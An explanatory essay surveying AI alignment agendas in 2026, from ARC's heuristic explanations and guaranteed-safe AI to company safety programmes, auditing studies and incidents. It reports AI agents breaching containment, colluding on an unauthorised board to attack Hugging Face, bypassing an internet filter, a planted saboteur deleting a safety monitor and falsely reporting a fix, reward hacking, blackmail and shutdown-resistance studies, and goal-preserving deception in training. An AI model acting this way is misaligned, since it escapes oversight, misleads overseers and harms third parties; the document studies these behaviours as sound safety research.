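Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists among the agenda's outputs, turns this belief into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, meaning circuits whose input can always be worked out from their output. If such a circuit has 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of these inputs has a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,000 of them should therefore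 do so, and it would be an enormous coincidence if none did.

The conjecture is that a fast program could check explanations for such coincidences in circuits of any size. Every circuit with no such cases would have a short explanation that the program accepts, but the program would reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. This is less demanding than proof, because the program may be wrong about a few random circuits. Even if the conjecture is true and these explanations exist, finding one could still be impossibly slow.

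### Objections, and the case for a backup

Cryptography provides a reason to think that ARC's worst-case demands are impossible to meet. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished network would reveal a hidden failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview from 2026 by an ARC researcher, accepts this and proposes to watch the training process instead, recording each piece of structure as it forms. ARC would allow this about as much computation as the training itself, and considers doubling the total well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. This narrows the goal, because the method would not work on a network whose training nobody had watched.

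A related weakness of the builder-and-breaker game is that it can eliminate a method that would have worked on almost every network people build. Christiano and colleagues reply that a worst-case solution might be easier to find than a practical one, because researchers can test ideas on simple examples without waiting for experiments. That hope was reasonable in 2021, but mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC once expected to help with the diamond problem, is now mostly on hold. The 2026 overview says its author can't begin to explain how it would work.

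It is also unclear whether the results will extend to large models. According to the same overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it to correct an estimate, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Real inputs are also hard to handle, because no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs from samples but analyse the model mechanistically, since training may have shaped the model to fool people and nothing has shaped the inputs to do so. This division seems sensible, but ARC has spent very little time on it. ARC's site features a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to the agenda.

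Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, after working on AI safety for the US government. In *returning to arc* (Christiano, 2026), he says ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

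He argues for trying anyway because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then gain months or years by slowing development, but he expects them to spend much of that time on emergencies, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers a good result for a project of its size. These numbers are personal judgements, but he thinks the agenda is specific enough that ARC could well find out within 6 to 12 months if it is failing.

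In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks on why AI systems might try to take over, why they might succeed, and what people could do about it. He said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. He stressed that no model or set of past cases can supply a probability, but he felt that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

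Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, called ARC's work a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. Christiano does not rely on it. He called the current fixes promising but partial, said developers might need to slow down or stop, and discussed safety standards and international coordination in the third lecture. He also sees a meaningful risk of a takeover within 6 to 12 months, about as long as ARC may need to learn whether its approach is failing. Even if the approach works, ARC would have to extend it to the largest models, so the backup might be ready too late unless development slows.

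## Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI: quantified bounds on harm

ARC tries to predict a network's failures by analysing the network itself. Other researchers would leave the network unexplained and have a separate program check what it proposes to do. Before the AI system acts, that program would have to show that the chance of harm is below an agreed limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

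Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with better theory the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

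### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof or a limit on a probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The rankings are not comparable between components.

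| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
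| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | An automated search for inputs that fool the system |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
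| 7 | – | Everything people might want in any context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a figure for how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 9, a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so nobody has to understand it. Engineers can also mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors very rigorously and the people around it less so.

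### A controller for a power grid

In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on these methods, gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and a large enough fall can cause a blackout. Suppose the specification requires the frequency to stay within 0.5 Hz of its target (the numbers in this example are invented).

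The world model describes how the frequency responds when the controller adjusts batteries and power stations. It also has to allow for households and faults. It doesn't predict what people will do, but assumes that all such disturbances together can shift the frequency by at most 0.1 Hz in any second. The verifier then shows that, from any deviation up to 0.5 Hz, the controller's response at least halves the deviation within a second. A deviation of d therefore becomes at most

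d/2 + 0.1

If d is 0.5, the result is 0.35. A grid that is within its limits now will still be within them a second later, and by the same argument will stay within them. This argument covers every sequence of events the model allows, which no number of tests could do.

A real grid has far too many variables for anyone to find such an argument by hand. Ammann's programme therefore studies neural certificates. Researchers train a network to find a quantity that does the same job as the deviation in this example. A small, trusted program then checks that the quantity has the right properties, which is much easier than finding it.

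The guarantee depends on the model. If two power stations fail in the same second and shift the frequency by 0.3 Hz, a deviation of 0.5 can become 0.55. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions no longer describe this grid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this risk in the calculation. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each period, the specification will hold for n periods with a probability of at least

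(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a year, this comes to 99.1% if ε is one in a million per hour, and 42% if ε is one in 10,000 per hour. The proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from past data and judgement.

The specification also omits some harms. The controller could keep the frequency steady by disconnecting a city. Engineers would add a rule against that, and perhaps another to protect hospitals, but the guarantee would still cover only the harms they had listed. It also would not cover an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings, unless the model accounted for such attacks.

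Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions, in case the model is wrong. If the measurements and predictions don't match, a simpler backup controller takes over, because a power grid can't simply be switched off. The certificate would then have to cover the controller, the monitor and the backup working together.

### Can anyone specify the world, or harm?

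A grid is a fairly easy case. Critics of formal verification doubt that anyone can describe the physical world, or human harm, precisely enough for a system with wider powers. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Using a simpler stand-in for harm would invite reward hacking. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

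Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker instead of false. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan to take control would have to predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are too. Finally, they note that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs requires writing those assumptions down, where regulators and the public can challenge them.

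The point about written assumptions is good, and it would hold even if most guarantees were weak. The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing, because a system needs only one working plan to take control, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can audit, which would put it at level 1.

On specifying harm, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what people want. AI systems could help to write one, for example by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. Engineers could start with harms that are easy to define, for example by building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Such devices would be useful even if nobody ever specified harm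 in general, but they don't answer the objection about general-purpose systems.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

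In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs.

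The programme also cut back its work on physical systems. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects will finish, including one that has interviewed more than 80 people about drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. But ARIA dropped the next round in favour of cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot, hoping that companies might then not make high-risk AI openly available, and it considers that hope disproved. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

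Formal verification has a better record in software than almost anywhere else. In an earlier project of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. A program's behaviour is also much easier to describe exactly than a person's. In the past, writing proofs took too much work as programs got larger, but AI agents may be able to do most of it. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Secure software would limit what a hostile AI system could break into, but it would not bound the harm from everything else the system might do. The 2024 framework had the more ambitious aim of bounding that harm.

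In January 2026, Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, the news site Transformer reports in *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Even 5% would be an extraordinary risk by the standards of any other industry. He thinks current models are more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to oversee stronger ones. But that evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly check. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

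### Scientist AI

Nobody can write a world model by hand for most of what an AI agent might do, so Yoshua Bengio proposes to train one. His Scientist AI would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. It could help scientists form hypotheses. It could also estimate whether another system's proposed action would cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that researchers could use it to design even smarter systems, and that using AI agents to help with this would be especially dangerous.

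*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to install a software patch. The Scientist AI predicts what the patch would do, and a separate program allows the installation only if the predicted risk is within fixed limits.

Bounding harm is difficult because several theories may fit the evidence but predict different levels of danger. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, it may outvote the only member who sees the danger. If it always follows the most worried member, it will be safe but may never approve anything.

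Their method lies between these extremes. Each theory has a weight, which depends on how likely it seemed at the start and how well it has predicted the data since. The checker ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory as plausible if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all likelier theories)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept.

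Suppose an agent wants to install a patch on a hospital's computers, and there are three theories about what will happen (the numbers are invented).

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight as a share of itself and all likelier theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the patch works as intended | 0.90 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B: it slows down patient records | 0.08 | 2% | 0.082 |
| C: it interferes with the drug pumps | 0.02 | 60% | 0.02 |

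Whether the checker allows the patch depends on which theories count.

| Theories that count | Estimated chance of harm | Allowed if the limit is 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| All three, averaged by weight | 1.45% | Yes |
| A only (α = 0.1) | 0.1% | Yes |
| A and B (α = 0.05) | 2% | Yes |
| A, B and C (α = 0.01) | 60% | No |

Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem that helps developers choose α. Suppose developers accept a risk δ that the checker ever discards the true theory. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the checker always keeps the true theory and its estimate is never below the true chance of harm. If the three theories started out equally likely and δ is 5%, the guarantee holds if α is below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. Of the three settings in the table, only 0.01 is low enough. At that setting, the checker blocks a patch that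 is 90% likely to be fine, but further evidence can change the decision. If C's weight falls to 0.005, the checker drops C and the estimate falls to 2%.

Bengio and colleagues tried this in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the checker rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely blew up but got little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the checker did about as well as one that averaged the theories. Even a checker given the true odds let the agent blow up often if it accepted a 10% risk each time, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion. A limit on the risk of each action is therefore much weaker than a limit on total risk.

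The method may also help with a version of ARC's diamond problem. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish them. A checker with a small enough α keeps both theories and uses the higher estimate of the probability of harm. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the checker can block the first attempt to tamper.

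Like KWIK learning, the method works only if the true theory is among those it considers. In practice, a neural network would also have to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors, and how to stop an agent from learning to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Can a predictor be free of goals?

A checker with its own goals might approve a harmful plan because the plan served those goals. Isolating the checker does not remove this danger. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an AI system that can only answer questions still affects the world through its answers, and might persuade its operators to give it more control. One solution in the paper is to restrict the system to a short list of safe answers, but this rules out most questions people would want to ask a scientist.

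In 2025 Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), mostly written at LawZero, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a system can learn to predict without acquiring goals. They think current training creates goals in two main ways. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and RLHF then rewards it for the effect its answers have on people.

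To keep the system from imitating people, they would rewrite its training data. For example, the sentence "I must not be switched off" would become a record that a certain author wrote those words on a certain date. The system would have to explain why the author wrote them, and would estimate separately whether the claim was true. People could then ask it what is true instead of what a person would say.

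They would also train the system on a fixed set of data. Neither the training signal nor the developers' choice between versions would depend on what happened after anyone used the system's predictions. The system could still predict the effects of its own answers, but training would never reward it for causing them.

Self-fulfilling predictions make this harder. Suppose a bank's customers will withdraw their money if the system predicts that the bank will fail, and leave it there if the system predicts that the bank will survive. Either prediction would come true, so the choice between them can't be based on accuracy, and whatever makes that choice controls whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary code outside the predictor make the choice, using explicit rules that people can audit.

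Training might still produce a predictor with a hidden goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They sort possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They expect C to be small because training does not reward causing harm.

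The inequality matters less than the assumption that C is small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not measure. A single hidden goal could produce all the necessary errors at once, so they need not be a series of coincidences. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the errors, nothing in training directly favours them. This is a good reply to the worry that training would select for harmful behaviour, but a weaker one to the possibility that a hidden goal develops as a by-product of something useful. To predict people who plan and deceive, the system has to represent planning and deception in detail, and nobody has shown that it will use those representations only to model other people.

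Their argument also deliberately leaves out several dangers. The predictor could make errors because its data were poor, or somebody could misuse it. A short program could also query it for the action most likely to achieve some aim and then carry out that action. The program and predictor together would be an agent, which Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule out. They also think the system might contain knowledge it cannot express in words, so they regard ARC's problem as only partly solved.

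LawZero's 2026 paper presents a theory and a set of requirements, but not a finished method for rewriting the training data. It also leaves to experiment the central assumption that the system will learn to treat "X is true" differently from "people say X". Bengio and colleagues propose to test this by asking a trained system both whether a claim is true and whether people say it, and by checking that its factual answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.

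## Studying today's models to prepare for stronger ones: the AI companies' programmes

Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI would both require developers to build AI differently. The largest AI companies plan to keep training large neural networks, so their safety teams look for methods that fit into that process. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

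Shah and colleagues would handle most risks of a new technology by releasing it in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. That approach is not adequate for harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, but precautions taken without much evidence may turn out to be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, they would prepare now for dangers that could arise from foreseeable abilities and leave more speculative ones until there is more evidence.

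### Five assumptions

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Leading systems will keep coming from learning and search, with more computing power and data | Safety methods should fit into present training |
| AI will not stop at human ability | People cannot be the only overseers, so AI systems have to help judge AI systems |
| Nobody knows when powerful systems will arrive, but it could be by 2030 | Methods must be ready for use at short notice |
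| AI that does research could speed up its own development | AI may have to do more of the safety research too |
| Abilities grow without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow | Researchers can test their methods on each generation, and need not plan for arbitrarily capable systems |

Shah and colleagues consider two ways the first assumption might fail. If progress stalls, their work will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. If a different approach to AI takes over, they would have to rethink the whole plan, though they see no other approach making similar progress.

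The last assumption is the main difference between this approach and those of ARC and MIRI, whose researchers want methods that work however capable a system becomes. Shah and colleagues accept that oversight has unsolved problems in the worst case, but expect people with AI assistance to be able to oversee a system moderately more capable than they are. They assume that AI improves gradually relative to inputs such as research effort, which doesn't guarantee gradual progress over time. If automated research did ten years of work in one, AI might still pass through every intermediate stage, but researchers would have a tenth of the time to learn from each.

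They also postpone some problems, such as goal drift, in which a model learns so much while in use that its concepts change, and its goals with them. In 2025 they thought models learned too little in use for this to happen soon, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Solving puzzles is very different from changing one's goals, but the score removes one of the reasons for postponing work on goal drift.

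### Two lines of defence

The programme concentrates on misuse, where a user wants to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI system knowingly does harm its developer did not intend. The first defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the right goal. Developers would use debate or a similar method to judge the model's work, then search for situations where it behaves badly and add them to its training.

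The second line, which researchers call AI control, is there in case the first fails. Developers treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limit what it can reach, and monitor what it does. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful (the numbers are invented). A fast, less capable monitor flags 19 of those and 1% of the harmless ones. A slower, more capable model then examines about 10,000 actions instead of a million and refers the worst to people, but nobody examines the harmful action that the first monitor missed. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers also train the monitored model on the monitor's verdicts, it could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

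Control is also of limited use for building the next generation of models. A misaligned model kept under control might do alignment research badly in ways that are hard to spot, while an aligned one would do its best to align its successor. Google DeepMind wants AI to speed up alignment research but, unlike the Superalignment team, doesn't make automating it the main aim.

To decide whether the defences are good enough, developers would write a safety case. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument it could make about misalignment:

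- **Inability.** The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Tests of its abilities can support this, but the argument may soon stop applying.
- **Supervision.** Developers would notice harmful behaviour and stop it. To test this, a red team (people who play the attacker) trains or prompts the model to attempt harm. The argument has to hold even if the AI monitors are misaligned and choose not to report what they see.
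- **Incentives.** Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it. Distribution shift is the main weakness here.
- **Understanding.** Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs. Nobody is close to this.

### Planning for several levels of difficulty

Anthropic's researchers start from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, uses a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that shows how hard it might be. Its levels include the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. If alignment is as hard as the steam engine, developers can find bad behaviour by testing and train it away, and Hubinger thinks they would probably succeed. He also thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, and that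 developers would then have to deal with faults their tests can't reveal.

Hubinger's list of research directions covers both. Control and automated research would help developers get more useful work out of systems they don't fully trust. Interpretability is for the harder case. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but he sees no clear reason it should get better at not thinking about the act. He also wants what he calls "one-shotting alignment", a training process that developers can trust even when they can't check the result. He suspects the best evidence for such a process will come from trying it first on models whose flaws researchers already know.

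Shah and colleagues consider their own programme similar to Anthropic's, with much more emphasis on monitoring, security and training for unusual situations.

### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study for convenience. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines the term as a model that people build to show a certain behaviour so they can study it before it arises in leading systems.

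In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a small Claude model the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users would not want it. (A reward model is the network that predicts people's judgements in RLHF.) They did this in three steps:

1. They invented 52 flaws in reward models and trained the model on AI-written articles, memos and abstracts that presented these flaws as real. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Another was a dislike of answers that advise people to see a doctor.
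2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and left the other five out of this training.
3. They trained it to keep the objective secret under hostile questioning.

The model then exploited the five remaining flaws as well and even picked up new ones, so it had learned something more general than the 47 tricks. After reading a made-up news story about reward models that gave higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code, it put a pointless code block into an answer about solar panels.

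Four teams who knew none of this then audited the model. Three had the model and its training data, as a developer would, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. The successful teams found the objective through the few documents that described the flaws. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that splits a network's internal activity into features people can often recognise, but a simpler search by meaning could have worked too.

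Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have made the audit too easy. A real objective could come from influences scattered throughout training, without any text that describes it. The result therefore gives some confidence that developers can find a goal described in the training text, but much less that they could find an undescribed goal in a stronger model. The fourth team's failure is a single case, but it should worry outside evaluators who have no more access than that team had. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model so others could try their own methods.

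Anthropic later tested a light version of its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and said the service was fixed. A human auditor working with an AI auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. Alone, the AI auditor reported only one saboteur. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised its results from about 2,100 conversations.

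These saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection, so the audit was a fairly basic test. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that it is hard to show an audit has caught everything.

### A flaw nobody chose

Marks and colleagues chose their model's objective, whereas *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a flaw that Betley, Tan and colleagues had not intended to create. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user, and the model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), this happened about 20% of the time with GPT-4o and about 50% with the later GPT-4.1. The broader misalignment did not appear in a control experiment where the users in the training data asked for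 insecure code for a computer security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

Other researchers have produced the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0 to 40.7%.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates between 3.7% and 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd data about unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned, so some of the effect may come from unusual training in general. That would not easily explain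 the largest rates, though those come from other models and judges.

GPT-4.1's higher rate suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Later results are more informative about stronger systems. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which reward hacking in a company's real training environments led to broad misalignment. It also cites experiments in which models given common remedies, such as added harmless data, passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled their original training. A developer can therefore get a good test result from a misaligned model, even if the model is neither clever nor following a plan.

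### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argue that researchers read too much into such behaviour. They compare studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which looked like a new phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

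Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few controls, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that attributes intentions to models. In one study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models can hide their abilities, but it may only show that models follow instructions. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair, but this happened in a fictional scenario where the researchers had closed off the model's other options.

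Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating such experiments with a mundane scenario. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. A model told both to finish a set of maths problems and to shut down may waver for the same reason. In support, they cite a later investigation that traced much of the apparent resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

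People who build these demonstrations mostly accept that claims about how often models would misbehave in ordinary use need controls. But they argue that a single example refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules, and that a red team's job is to find such examples. They are less willing to give up words like "pretend" and "want". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. Defenders of these words answer that users deal with the character, so the character's aims matter whatever produces them.

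The reply about users is a good one as far as safety is concerned, because the files are lost even if the agent was playing a character when it deleted them. But it doesn't help researchers predict which character a model will adopt in a new situation, and the controls are essential for that. The criticism hardly applies to the audits, because researchers plant the flaw themselves and measure only whether others find it. Summerfield and colleagues also praise Betley and colleagues for carefully testing the conditions under which the misalignment generalises.

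Some newer work is meant to be more realistic. *Training Natural Schemers* describes training a model with an ordinary business rule that conflicts with the model's goal, without telling it about the conflict. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments were unrealistic but still describes the behaviour as worrying, and reports a search for incidents outside the laboratory.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

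From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

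Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. The agents in all these tests were supposed to attack something, so the incidents are stronger evidence of poor containment than of hidden goals.

A break-in at one company is far below Shah and colleagues' threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't refute a safety case based on a model's inability to cause such harm. It is more damaging to safety cases based on supervision, because the victim disclosed the attack before the developer had traced it, and hundreds of agents cooperated when they should not have been able to communicate. A safety case that relies on AI monitors would have to show that those monitors could not cooperate in this way.

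OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

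In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety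 tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### Whether good behaviour will last

These events fit the assumption of continuity fairly well. The failures were serious, but people noticed them, survived them and changed their methods. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, had argued that failures would follow this pattern. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK," he wrote of alignment, in a passage that Transformer quotes. He thinks new models cost too much and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. He adds that training on human text gives models a good understanding of human values, which researchers in 2019 did not know how to provide. Jan Leike,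 despite his remark about "easy mode", also expects to adapt safeguards step by step as models improve.

Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned. He argues that this is weak evidence about later ones, because developers have not yet faced the conditions that made people expect alignment to be hard. When he wrote in November 2025, people could still read and understand what models did. He also reviewed three ways training might produce misaligned goals, with estimates he had made in early 2024.

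| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, 2024 estimate | Situation in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Mostly had not happened, so he lowered it to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Had happened, in forms that were easy to detect |
| Much reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because companies had done little of it |

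He worries most about the last of these. Training a model to run a profitable business for years would reward the usual instrumental goals, and the model might become an agent with long-term goals. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals. Since its behaviour would already receive the maximum reward, further training would not correct those goals.

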